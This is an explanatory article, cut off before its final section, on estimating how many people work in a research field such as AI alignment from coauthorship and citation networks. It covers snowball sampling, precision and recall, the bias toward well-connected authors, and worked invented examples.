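# Estimating the size of a research community from coauthorship and citation networks

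## What it means to count a research community

A research community is the set of people who study the same subject, usually across many universities, companies and countries. Counting members is easy when membership is formal, as it is for doctors in a country that keeps a register of those it licenses. Most research fields have no register, so analysts estimate their size from publication records, which show who wrote papers together and which papers cite which. They compile a list of names from these records, check how many belong to the field, and adjust for people the list misses.

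In some fields, journals offer a simple way to set the boundary. *Information Metrics (iMetrics)* (2012) uses them to define the specialty that studies publications and citations statistically. It counts every article in *Scientometrics* and the *Journal of Informetrics* as part of the field, along with the relevant articles from a third journal with a broader scope. This misses some work, since at least four other journals also publish research in the field, but according to the paper, the three core journals publish most of the field's original research.

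AI alignment has no such set of journals. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend them to have. *AI safety* is a broader term that covers alignment and other work on preventing harm from AI systems, such as making them robust to hostile inputs, removing unwanted bias and monitoring them in use.

Work on alignment appears in workshops, preprints, technical reports and online forums, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*, a post about plans for a dedicated journal. That journal began inviting its first papers only in 2026. Its founders' announcement, *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, excludes benchmark papers and any evaluation of models that brings no theoretical or conceptual advance, so even a complete set of its issues would cover only part of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at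 Georgetown University found no authoritative journal for AI safety as a whole, and no single category for it in the leading research repositories. ETO's staff wrote their own definition, which lists alignment as one of ten topics, and they ask readers to treat the resulting figures as estimates.

Choosing a definition of a research community is part of measuring its size. Zitt, Lelu and colleagues (2019) write in *Bibliometric delineation of scientific fields* that scientific domains have "no ground truth". In their account, sponsors, scientists and analysts agree on a rule for *field delineation*, which means deciding which papers or people belong to a field. The rule determines the *target population*, the people an estimate is meant to count, specified by topic, period and level of involvement.

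Small changes to the rule for who counts can change the estimate a lot. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, used "alignment" to mean only direct work on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concluded that almost nobody does it. A commenter considering the same people replied that research on supervising current models, and on understanding how they work internally, counts too, and put the total at a few hundred.

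### Why the number matters

Much of the interest in the size of the alignment field comes from an argument about neglect. The first people to enter a field can take its most promising problems, and later arrivals work on what remains, so each extra worker adds less as the field grows. Suppose total progress rises with the logarithm of the number of workers, *n*. One more worker then adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*, so a newcomer to a field of 400 contributes ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 4,000. An error in the count therefore changes the estimate of a newcomer's contribution by the same factor.

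*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on major AI risks at a few thousand, and notes that a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the newspaper columnist Parmy Olson (2026) used headcounts to criticise AI companies' spending, suggesting that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

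The argument from neglect assumes diminishing returns, which may not hold in a very young field, where new people bring the supervisors, shared tools and reviewers that everyone else lacks. A field may also be small because its problems are intractable. Better counting cannot resolve either problem. But anyone who accepts the argument needs to know how much labour the field already receives, which a count of authors does not measure.

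### Four quantities that share a name

"The number of people in the field" can mean any of four things:

- everyone who has ever written a paper on the subject;
- the authors active in a given year, meaning those with at least one paper on the subject that year;
- the people employed on it, whether or not they publish;
- the *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), a unit of labour in which two people at half time make one.

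An invented research group shows how much these counts can differ. In 2026 its professor spends a fifth of her time on the subject. A postdoctoral researcher and an engineer work on it full time, but the engineer, who runs the experiments, is never listed as an author. Two doctoral students each spend half their time on it; one published a first paper in 2026 and the other has not yet published. The professor and the postdoctoral researcher also published in 2026. One of their papers was coauthored by a statistician from another department, who did her part of the work in 2025 and has since returned to her own research. Eight former members wrote papers with the group in earlier years and then left the subject.

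| Quantity, for 2026 | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ever wrote a paper | Professor, postdoctoral researcher, one student, statistician, eight former members | 12 |
| Authors active in the year | Professor, postdoctoral researcher, one student, statistician | 4 |
| People employed on the subject | Professor, postdoctoral researcher, engineer, both students | 5 |
| FTEs | 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.2 |

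The largest figure is almost four times the smallest. Unlike the others, the first quantity can never fall. If the group closed tomorrow, the count would still be twelve authors. The second and third are close in size here, but they don't cover exactly the same people. The statistician is an active author but is not employed to work on the subject, while the engineer and one of the students are employed to work on it but have no papers.

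Some writers mix these quantities up. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) gives the same estimate first as 400 FTE and then as around 400 people. If everyone divided their time as the invented group does, 400 FTE would mean 625 people.

Publication records provide direct evidence about only the first two quantities. An analyst needs other information to estimate jobs or hours from the number of authors.

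### Two kinds of network

Publication records yield two networks, and five invented papers are enough to show the difference.

| Paper | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ito, Jansen | none of the five |
| 2 | Jansen, Khan | 1 |
| 3 | Khan, Lopez | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Moreau | 2 |
| 5 | Novak, Okafor | 3, 4 |

In a *coauthorship network*, the points are authors, and a line joins two authors who have written a paper together. The five papers give seven points and four lines: Ito–Jansen, Jansen–Khan, Khan–Lopez and Novak–Okafor. The network has three separate pieces. An analyst who starts from Ito and follows the lines finds only four of the seven authors: Ito, Jansen, Khan and Lopez. The search can't reach Moreau, who writes alone and so has no lines, or Novak and Okafor, who are connected only to each other.

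In a *citation network*, the points are papers, and an arrow runs from each paper to every paper it cites. Six arrows connect the same five papers into one piece. An analyst who starts from paper 1 and follows arrows in either direction reaches papers 2 and 3, then papers 4 and 5. Together, the five papers list all seven people as authors.

Citations can link researchers who have never met, so they connect more people than coauthorship does, but they are also more likely to lead outside the field. If paper 3 also cited a statistics textbook, the textbook's author would join the list. Coauthorship is stronger evidence that two people worked together, but it does not show that they share a field. In the invented group, for example, the statistician's link to the professor is as strong as anyone else's.

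### Invisible colleges

The idea that such links could reveal a community is older than the databases that make it practical. An *invisible college* is an informal group of scientists who know each other's work. *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase to a circle that met around 1660 and became the Royal Society of London in 1663. Three centuries later, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, gave it a measurable meaning. Price (1965) observed that papers at the research front cite one another in dense clumps, with much weaker connections between clumps. He estimated that a typical clump represented the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two, and suggested that they were often the invisible college of their field. At that size, a field of a thousand people would contain about ten colleges,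 so an analyst who had found one would have identified only about a tenth of the field.

Price encouraged a small group of sociologists, including Diana Crane, to test whether these communities were real. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that they began by asking whether scientists in an area formed social groups or only read each other's work, without personal contact. For her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, she combined publication data with questionnaires, studying 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. She concluded that researchers form subgroups with strong informal ties, and that weaker ties connect those subgroups to other fields.

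In a 1969 paper, Crane reported that scientists answering her questionnaire named people who had never published in the area as often as they named scientists within it. Coauthorship may behave differently, but this suggests that personal ties cross a field's boundary as well as connect people inside it. Crane also found that a tie to one or more of the most productive scientists connected less productive ones to a large network of influence and communication, which suggests that well-connected people are good starting points for a count.

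The other result comes from a community with a membership list. In the 1960s the US National Institutes of Health organised an exchange of memos among researchers on a topic in cell biochemistry, which Price and his colleague Donald Beaver studied. According to a summary of their findings by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, the exchange had 517 members in 28 countries and produced 533 memos with 1,239 authorships, counting each name on a memo as one authorship. Adding up authorships instead of people would have put the group at well over twice its true size. Most authors appeared on only one memo, a pattern that makes it hard to say who is a member of a field.

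All of this work assumes that publications reflect most of what matters about how a scientific community behaves, an assumption Zitt and colleagues call the bibliometric hypothesis. They add that the method misses personal relationships that don't show up in publications.

### From a list to a size

Any list built from these networks will include some people who do not belong and omit some who do. Two fractions measure these errors. *Precision* is the share of the list that belongs to the target population, and *recall* is the share of the target population that is on the list.

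*Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez, 2018) reviews attempts to collect nanoscience papers by searching for the prefix "nano". The search misses papers on graphene and fullerenes that never use the prefix, which lowers recall. It also matches unrelated terms such as "nanosecond", which lowers precision. Adding more search terms usually raises recall but lowers precision.

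The two fractions are enough to turn the length of a list into the size of a field. Let *L* be the length of the list, *N* the true size of the target population, and *C* the number of people on the list who belong. By definition precision is *C*/*L* and recall is *C*/*N*. So *C* equals *L* × precision, and it also equals *N* × recall. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *N* gives

true size = list length × precision ÷ recall.

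If a list of 1,000 names has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5, 600 of the people on it belong to the field. Those 600 are half of the field, so the field has 1,200 people. This calculation is exact, provided that each entry on the list stands for exactly one person.

A list can have the right length by accident, because wrong names offset missing ones whenever precision equals recall. In a field of 1,200 people, a list of 1,200 names with precision and recall both at 0.5 gives exactly the right total, although 600 of its names are wrong and 600 of the right people are missing. A match between a list's length and someone else's estimate is therefore poor evidence that the list is accurate. There is also no reason to expect the errors to keep offsetting each other when an analyst repeats the search a year later to measure growth.

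Both fractions depend on the target population. Suppose the 1,000 names came from a search for AI safety, and 150 of them work on alignment. The list then has a precision of 0.15 for alignment researchers. If those 150 are three quarters of everyone in alignment, the estimated size of the alignment community is 200, compared with the earlier estimate of 1,200 for AI safety.

In practice, analysts have to estimate both fractions, and an error in either can change the result considerably. Someone who checks 100 names at random and finds that 60 belong knows the precision only to within about ten percentage points. In the example above, that uncertainty alone gives a range of 1,000 to 1,400 people. A recall of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 1,200 to 1,500.

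Recall is harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, an analyst only has to look up the people on the list. Recall also depends on the people missing from it, so the analyst needs a second set of names from the same field, found another way, to check how many are already on the list. If both methods favour the same prominent people, nearly all of the second set will be on the list, which makes recall look higher than it is and the field look smaller.

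## Building a list from seed authors and their coauthors

One way to list the people in a field is to start with a few who certainly belong, add their coauthors, then add those people's coauthors, and so on. The result is a *coauthorship snowball*. A *seed* is an author or paper chosen at the start, and a *wave* is everyone newly reached in one round by following links from the previous round.

The term "snowball sampling" comes from survey research, where it has two meanings. In the statistical sense, which Stivala, Gallagher and colleagues (2020) use in *Using Sampled Network Data With The Autologistic Actor Attribute Model*, researchers draw the seeds at random and then follow their links for a set number of waves. The looser sense covers any search of this kind among people whom ordinary sampling cannot reach, and *On the Concept of Snowball Sampling* (2011) calls it the more common in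 practice. A field with no register has no list from which to draw random seeds, so counting its members means using the looser version, and formulas that assume random seeds do not apply.

For a research field, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the seed authors.
2. Fetch the papers that each of them published within a set period.
3. List the coauthors on those papers.
4. Test each new person for relevance to the field.
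5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the people who pass, and for nobody else.
6. Stop after a fixed number of waves, or when few new people pass.

### Seeds and papers

Famous researchers make convenient seeds because people agree on who they are and they tend to have links to many others. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* examines the shortest chains of coauthors between each scientist in a physics archive and everyone else. On average, 64% of a scientist's chains ran through a single collaborator, which suggests that a few well-placed people give access to most of a network.

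Famous authors chosen as seeds often come from the same circle. Price put a typical invisible college at about 100 authors, and a search that starts inside one may take several waves of coauthors to leave it. The alternative is to pick seeds from different subtopics, countries and employers, but that requires someone who already knows the subtopics.

Asking several people to nominate seeds is a compromise. *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a survey of research that combines data visualisation with the humanities, used papers as seeds. Each of its six authors nominated five works, other than their own, that had shaped the field. They still expected to miss isolated pockets of research. A snowball sample favours well-connected people whatever the seeds, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out.

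The analyst next chooses which years of papers to include. Newman used five years, 1995 to 1999, partly because people enter and leave a profession, and a short window keeps the network roughly static. A longer window adds links but also includes more people who have left the field. To estimate how many authors were active in a given year, the analyst can follow links from several years and then count only authors with a relevant paper in that year.

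The analyst must also decide whether to follow all of a person's papers or only the on-topic ones. Following only on-topic papers keeps out most outsiders, because everyone added has written at least one relevant paper. But someone has to judge whether each paper is on topic, and some members of a field are linked only through papers on other topics. Newman gives the example of Duncan Watts and László Barabási, who both studied social networks and knew each other's research well. The shortest chain of coauthors between them included a paper on spin glasses, a topic in the physics of magnetism, so a search restricted to papers on social networks would have missed that link.

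### Testing each new person

The simplest relevance test uses the interests that researchers list on their own profiles. Lande and Andrushchenko (2016), in *Formation of subject area and the co-authors network*, used Google Scholar profiles to build a snowball sample for physical optics. They started from the most cited author who listed "physical optics" and added everyone on that person's list of coauthors. They then moved to the most prominent author whose interests contained both "physic" and "optics", and repeated the process until no such author remained or they reached a preset limit. The resulting network had 207 people.

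This test was loose. One researcher on the route listed quantum computing and superconductivity, and passed because his other interests included "quantum physics" and "microwave quantum optics". The test also controlled only where the search went next, so coauthors of the people who passed joined the network whether or not they would have passed themselves. To count the researchers in a field, an analyst needs to apply the test to everyone on the list.

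A stricter option is to require a minimum number of relevant papers. This removes people like the statistician in the invented research group, who helped with one paper and went back to her own subject. It also removes doctoral students who have published only their first paper, and a young field may have many of them.

The minimum number of papers required for inclusion has a large effect on the count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They left out preprints, partly because gathering them through a network would have distorted their study of that network. The conference papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 had written at least two, so raising the minimum from one paper to two cut the count by 78%. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on language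 technology for African languages, found 4,901 authors. Its coauthorship map has 173 connected authors when the minimum is five papers, and 66 when it is ten.

The right minimum number of papers depends on what is being estimated. One paper is enough for counting people who have tried working on a subject, but counting specialists requires a higher minimum. A minimum does not guarantee that everyone left on the list is a specialist, because papers by two people with the same name can be counted as one person's.

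### A worked case

An invented field shows what the relevance test does. The field has 600 members, each with 20 coauthors, of whom 8 belong to the field and 12 do not. Each outsider also has 20 coauthors, but only 1 belongs to the field. An analyst starts from 20 seed authors and follows every coauthor link for two waves without testing anyone for relevance.

If no two seeds share a coauthor, the first wave adds 20 × 8 = 160 members and 20 × 12 = 240 outsiders.

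In the second wave, each of those 160 members has 8 coauthors in the field. One is the seed who led to them, so the other 7 give 160 × 7 = 1,120 links. Many of these lead to the same people. If the links fall at random across the field, the chance that none of them reaches a particular member is (1 − 1/600)<sup>1,120</sup>, or about 15%. The second wave therefore adds about 355 of the 420 members not yet on the list.

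The 240 outsiders add no members, because each has written with only one person in the field, the seed who led to them. They add 19 outsiders each, or 4,560 in total, and the 160 members add another 1,920 outsiders.

The final list has 20 + 160 + 355 = 535 members and 240 + 1,920 + 4,560 = 6,720 outsiders, or about 7,250 names. Recall is 89%, but precision is only about 7%. About two thirds of the outsiders were added as coauthors of other outsiders.

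The arithmetic leaves out most links back to people already on the list. It allows for each newcomer's link to the person who led to them, and for random overlap among members, but assumes that the search never reaches the same outsider twice. Two people who write with the same colleague often write with each other, so real waves contain more repeats and grow more slowly. Stivala and colleagues took two waves from ten random seeds in a coauthorship network of 1,589 people who study networks, and reached 146 of them, about 9%.

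Even so, real snowball samples grow fast. Newman had 26 coauthors, and those people had 623 further coauthors between them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, started from the profiles of two of their own team and followed the listed coauthors for ten steps, with no relevance test. They wanted a large collection of profiles from every subject, and they gathered those of more than 1.6 million people in 153 countries, in fields from ecology to economics.

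The analyst of the invented field could instead test each new person and expand only from those who pass. If the test is perfect, the resulting list has no outsiders. It still has the same 535 members after two waves, because the rejected outsiders would have led to no new ones. The analyst has to test about 2,700 people this way, compared with more than 7,200 when testing only at the end.

Real tests misclassify some people, so the next table assumes a test that passes 90% of members and 5% of outsiders, with each person tested only once. The last three columns include the 20 seeds.

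| Wave | People tested | Members who pass | Outsiders who pass | Share who pass | Names on list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 144 | 12 | 39% | 176 | 93% | 27% |
| 2 | 2,298 | 308 | 98 | 18% | 582 | 81% | 79% |
| 3 | 5,616 | 68 | 277 | 6% | 927 | 58% | 90% |

After two waves the list has 582 names, close to the true size of 600. This match is a coincidence that occurs whenever precision and recall are nearly equal. A third wave expands the list to 927 names, although the field has not changed.

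### When to stop

Fixing the number of waves lets the analyst predict roughly how much work the search will take and repeat the same search a year later. But the right number depends on how densely the field's members work together, which the analyst usually does not know in advance.

The alternative is to watch the share of new people who pass, which falls in the table from 39% to 18% and then to 6%. The last figure is barely above the 5% of outsiders who pass by mistake, so most of the people who pass in the third wave (277 of 345) do not belong. An analyst can estimate the rate of wrong passes by applying the test to people known to work on other subjects, and stop adding waves once the share passing comes close to that rate.

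Some searches run until no new candidate passes the test for inclusion, which is safe only if the test makes very few mistakes. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) used this rule to find papers that mention Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias. The search followed citations and expanded only from papers whose text contained the website's name. A computer can check for a name almost without error, so the search eventually ran out of new papers that passed.

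Deciding whether someone works on AI alignment is much harder. In the invented field, each outsider accepted by mistake leads the search to 18 or 19 more outsiders. At a 5% error rate, the search accepts slightly fewer than one of them on average, so the chain of mistakes slowly dies out. At 6%, it accepts slightly more than one and spreads until it runs out of people in the database.

### Why connections do not mark the edge

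An analyst could try to let the network define the field, without any testing, by following coauthorship links until they ran out. The analyst would then count everyone in that *connected component*, a set of people joined by chains of coauthors and with no links to anyone outside it.

Following coauthor links until they run out fails because they rarely run out at the edge of a field. Newman built networks from four databases and found that the largest component held between 57% and 93% of all authors. The highest figure was for biomedicine, where about 1.4 million of 1.5 million authors belonged to one component. A chain of coauthors may join cancer researchers and dentists in that component, but they do not share a specialty. The lowest figure was for computer science, which Newman attributed partly to the database's incomplete coverage of the subject.

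People can also belong to a field without being connected to the rest of it through coauthors. *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008-2024)* (2026) looked at 92 authors who had each written at least five papers on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. Only 49 were in the largest connected group. In an extreme case, the mathematician Lucien Godeaux wrote 644 papers, 643 of them alone, by Newman's account. No chain of coauthors connects him to Paul Erdős, the prolific mathematician to whom others like to count their coauthorship links.

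The largest component also commonly becomes more densely connected as a research community grows and mixes, according to *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018). If two previously separate groups wrote one paper together, an analyst who counted only the largest component would see the field jump in size, even if nobody had joined it.

### A network of 200 AI safety papers

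In 2026, social science PhD students at Columbia University posted *What holds AI safety together?*, a coauthorship network for 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The network has 1,815 authors, and over 95% of them are in one connected component. The students read this as a sign of a "generally densely connected community".

The students chose the network's papers by hand rather than by snowball sampling, aiming to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, then followed social media and two online forums, and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four expert reading lists. Searching by prominent researcher favours papers that share authors, so part of the network's connectedness comes from how they collected the papers.

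Readers of the post questioned the selection. One thought 200 papers were too few and pointed out that research fellowship programmes keep public lists of their papers. MATS alone had about 185. The commenter estimated that adding all such lists would bring the total to 400 or 500 papers, and suggested collecting more from the websites of AI safety organisations. Another suggested comparing the network with one from a larger, less selective collection. A commenter called josh l objected that the students had in effect selected "what certain people treat as canon", and should say so. He noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 papers citing it on Google Scholar. He argued that even after strict filtering for relevance, the citing papers would represent a much larger population.

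The students agreed that a larger collection would be an important check and planned to try one eventually. Thieser, one of the students, answered the canon objection by writing that "every purposive sample is opinionated". They had considered a keyword rule, but worried that it would misrepresent a fragmented field that draws on several disciplines. They had also considered citations, she wrote, but found it hard to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and a citation can express disagreement as well as approval. Coauthorship was easier to interpret, and they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

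That defence is reasonable for the network's intended purpose, but the objections matter more when using 1,815 as the size of the field. The number depends heavily on how many papers the students picked. Their collection has about nine distinct authors per paper, so at the same rate 400 to 500 papers would give about 3,600 to 4,500 authors, or fewer if the added papers repeated many names. The figure also includes every coauthor, however small their part in AI safety, and leaves out anyone without a paper among the 200.

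The network is more useful for choosing seeds. Fewer than 10% of its authors have different affiliations on different papers, yet they make up over 60% of those with high *betweenness*, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chains between other people. A snowball sample that starts with researchers who have moved between universities and companies may therefore reach groups that other seeds would not.

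### Discounting large teams

A single paper with a long author list can add thousands of lines to a coauthorship network. If a line joins every pair of authors, a paper with *n* authors adds *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, so a paper by two people adds one and a paper by 101 adds 5,050. The longest author list in Newman's data had 1,681 names. In one high-energy physics database, scientists had an average of 173 collaborators in five years, and Newman doubted that anyone could know that many people well.

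Newman gave each tie between coauthors a weight. On a paper with *n* authors, each person has *n* − 1 coauthors. If each person divides their time equally among those coauthors, each tie gets a weight of 1/(*n* − 1). He then added up each pair's weights across papers. In his example, two authors share three papers, with four, two and three authors, so their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6.

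The main advantage of this rule is that every paper adds 1 to an author's total, however many coauthors it has. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, recommend the same formula for this reason. They point out that without weights, a paper written with 500 people adds 100 times as much to an author's total as a paper written with five.

The Columbia students used 1/√(*n* − 1) and called it Newman's weighting, but it is a weaker discount than the one in Newman's paper.

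| Authors on the paper | Weight of each tie, 1/(*n* − 1) | One author's total | Weight of each tie, 1/√(*n* − 1) | One author's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

With the square root, a paper by 101 people gives each author ten times as much total weight as a paper by two. Large teams, such as those behind some AI company papers, therefore keep more influence over any result that uses the weights. The formula does not affect the count of 1,815 authors or the 95% in one component, because a weight weakens a line without removing it.

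Weights do affect a count if the analyst uses them to decide whom to add. If the analyst follows only ties with a weight of at least 0.2, one shared paper is enough when it has at most six authors under Newman's formula, or at most 26 under the square-root formula. With the square-root formula, a single paper could therefore add 25 people to the list.

Batagelj (2019), in *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks*, objects that Newman's formula still gives too much influence to papers with many authors. Each author's ties on a paper add up to 1, so the paper's total weight grows with the size of the team. He describes an alternative in which all the ties from a paper add up to 1, so each tie on a ten-author paper has a weight of 1/45. The choice depends on whether equal weight should go to each author's decision to join a paper or to each paper. Newman's version is better for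 deciding whether to follow a link from one person to another, because it estimates how closely those two people worked together.

### Combining authors with other evidence

Even a well-weighted tie between two people doesn't show what they worked on. Rons (2018), in *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty*, uses a three-stage method that combines information about authors with where papers appear, the words in their titles, and the works they cite.

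First, the analyst takes a set of papers known to belong to the specialty, such as one scientist's publications, and adds the papers they cite. This makes the starting set less dependent on one person's collaborators. Rons adds cited papers but not the papers that cite the scientist, because the citing papers may come from quite different subjects.

Second, the analyst ranks the authors, sources, title words and references in the starting set by frequency, and takes items from the top of each list until they cover at least 80% of the papers. Sources are groups of journals with the same combination of subject categories, so a new journal can qualify. To match on title words, a paper needs at least two of the chosen words, since a single word is often used in other specialties.

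Third, the analyst searches a database for papers that match on at least three of the four. Allowing one mismatch lets in people whom a coauthor search would miss, such as someone who always writes alone but matches on sources, title words and references. A paper on an unrelated subject by a well-known member of the field matches on author but usually not on the other three.

Rons tried this on a biologist with 30 papers, and adding the cited works brought the starting set to 262. Of these, 89% matched on at least three fields but only 65% matched on all four, so requiring all four would have rejected about a third of the set. The full search found 8,172 papers from 2010 to 2012. A large part of them had none of the common authors from the starting set, so a search for those authors alone would have missed them.

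To check the result, Rons used four experts the biologist had suggested as reviewers. All four had papers that met the three-field rule, but for two of them these were only a small part of their work. One of the two studied a wide range of animals from a medical perspective, and the other specialised in a narrower group than the biologist did. Counting only people with most of their papers in the specialty would have excluded both experts.

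This was a test on one biologist, and Rons wanted a set of papers good enough for finding reviewers, not a complete one. The test shows that the method can recognise known experts, but it does not measure recall. AI alignment would also be harder than biology because it has no established set of journals. Much of the alignment work in journals or conferences appears alongside other machine learning research, so nearly any machine learning paper could match on source. The rule would then effectively require matches on only two of the other three fields, and an analyst might have to require all three to keep precision high.

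## Who the snowball reaches, who it misses, and how to estimate the rest

A snowball sample finds people through their coauthors, so it is more likely to reach someone with 30 coauthors than someone with one. The early waves therefore contain too many well-connected people, and some members of the field never appear however long the search runs.

### Why links lead to well-connected people

Network researchers use *degree*, *k*, to mean the number of links a person has. For coauthorship networks, this is the person's number of coauthors. In an invented field of ten authors, six have one coauthor, two have two, one has four and one has six. These counts add up to 20, so the average author has two coauthors.

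The network has ten links, with an author at each end. An analyst who picks one of the 20 ends at random has a 30% chance of finding the author with six coauthors, because that author is at six of the ends. Picking a name at random would give only a 10% chance.

| Coauthors | Authors | Chance of picking such an author at random | Chance of reaching such an author by a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 30% |
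| 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 30% |

The people reached by links have 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.3 coauthors on average, compared with 2 for the whole field. In general, a random link leads to a person with probability proportional to their degree, so the average degree of the people reached is ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩, where ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the mean squared degree. For the ten authors, this is 6.6/2 = 3.3. This average exceeds the mean degree by the variance of the degrees divided by their mean, so the two are equal only if everyone has the same number of coauthors.

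The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out this effect, now known as the friendship paradox, in 1991: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) notes that it can help researchers find highly connected people, for example to vaccinate them first. The effect can be very large in coauthorship networks. Eom and Jo (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in complex networks*, found that authors in the *Physical Review* journals had 58 coauthors on average, while their coauthors had 772. In a network built from Google Scholar profiles, the averages were 7 and 16. Papers with very long author lists probably explain much of the difference.

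### How the bias shrinks as the search grows

The bias is strongest at the start, because a search that adds each person only once gradually runs out of well-connected people to add. In *On the bias of BFS*, Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2010) calculated how quickly it fades in a model network where each person has a set number of links but the links are made at random. BFS, or breadth-first search, follows every link from everyone already found, wave by wave, like a coauthorship snowball with no relevance test.

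Their calculation gives each link a random time between 0 and 1 at which the search follows it. Someone with *k* coauthors is still missing at time *t* only if the search has followed none of their *k* links, which has probability (1 − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The next table applies this to a large random network with the same mix of degrees as the ten authors.

| Share of the field on the list | Chance that an author with 1 coauthor is on it | Chance that an author with 6 coauthors is on it | Average coauthors of people on the list |
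|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% | 3.3 |
| 18% | 10% | 47% | 3.1 |
| 64% | 50% | 98% | 2.4 |
| 94% | 90% | almost 100% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

When the list covers 64% of the field, it includes nearly all the authors with six coauthors, and 84% of the people still missing have only one coauthor. An expert who checks the list for well-known names will find almost all of them and may wrongly conclude that the list is nearly complete.

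Kurant and colleagues tested their prediction on Facebook, where they could draw users at random for comparison. The average user had 94 friends. Users found in 28 short searches averaged 324 friends, and users found in one search about 15 times as long as each short one averaged 286. Pooling many short searches is therefore more biased than running one long search that collects the same number of people. In most social networks, well-connected people tend to be linked to each other, and in simulations this made the bias early in a search stronger.

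Giving more weight to people with few links can correct for the bias. But the correction that Kurant and colleagues derived requires knowing the network's size or, equivalently, what share of it the search has covered. It can improve an estimate of, say, the average number of coauthors in a field of known size, but an analyst cannot use it to estimate the field's size. It also overcorrected for the long Facebook search, giving an average of 73 friends. They attributed this to differences between Facebook and a random network, such as the tendency of a user's friends to be friends with each other. In a longer version of the work, *Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling* (2011), they reported that the correction performed well on a wide range of internet networks.

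A *random walk*, which follows one randomly chosen link at a time and can return to people it has already visited, is easier to correct. The chance of visiting someone stays proportional to their degree, so weighting each visit by one divided by that person's degree removes the bias. On Facebook, this gave an average of 93.9 friends, which was almost exactly right. An analyst could use a random walk to estimate, for example, what share of a field works in companies, but not to compile a complete list of the field's members.

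In *Statistical properties of sampled networks*, Lee, Kim and Jeong simulated snowball samples from four networks, including a network of 49,983 authors who had posted papers on a preprint archive. Each sample started from one person and grew in layers until it reached a set size. Whether the first person was well connected made little difference, because the search found well-connected people within a few steps.

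The simulations also showed that a sample usually has all the links of the best-connected people but is missing many links of people found in the last wave, because the search stopped before following those links. These people look more isolated than they are, so an analyst who removes everyone with only one or two links to the rest of the list will lose many members found in the last wave. Fetching the last wave's papers first avoids this.

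### People whom no link reaches

More waves eventually reach most people with few coauthors, but not people who have no chain of coauthors leading to the seeds:

- authors who always write alone;
- groups who write only with each other;
- researchers in a country or language whose authors never write with those the search has found;
- people who do not publish, such as the engineer in the invented research group.

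A study of transportation research shows how large these gaps can be. *Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) covers 120,323 papers from 34 journals. Choi built a network of 41,551 authors with at least two papers each, linking two people if they had written at least two papers together. The largest connected component contained 67.4% of these authors, so a search that started there would never reach the other third. A snowball that followed every joint paper would reach more people, because Choi's rule leaves out pairs who wrote together only once. But the network also excludes authors with only one paper, who make up over 60% of the 168,090 authors in the full collection.

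In 1975 the largest component held only 3.4% of authors. Poor coverage of early journals in the collection may partly explain the increase since then, but snowball sampling still seems to work worse in a young field whose groups do not yet collaborate with each other.

Choi also grouped the authors by coauthorship and by how similar their papers were in topic. The two groupings matched poorly, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. One reason was geography, since researchers in North America, Europe, China and the Middle East seldom write together about pavement materials, even though it is among the most closely related topics in the collection.

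He called two authors "phantom collaborators" if they were very close in topic but at least three coauthorship steps apart. Using papers from before 2020, he predicted that about 434,000 such pairs would work together, but only 638 (less than 0.2%) had written a joint paper by 2025. That was 33 times the rate for randomly chosen pairs, so closeness in topic does make people more likely to work together. But an analyst who waits for a coauthorship link to reveal these people will miss nearly all of them.

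A snowball search could find someone three steps away in its third wave if everyone on the route passed the relevance test, but some routes are longer. In 2019 Choi was a doctoral student with two papers in the collection, five steps away from Lijun Sun, whose laboratory he later joined. A search starting from Sun would have needed five waves to find him.

Varied seeds and citation links can recover some of these people, but not those who do not publish.

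### Estimating the size from the seeds

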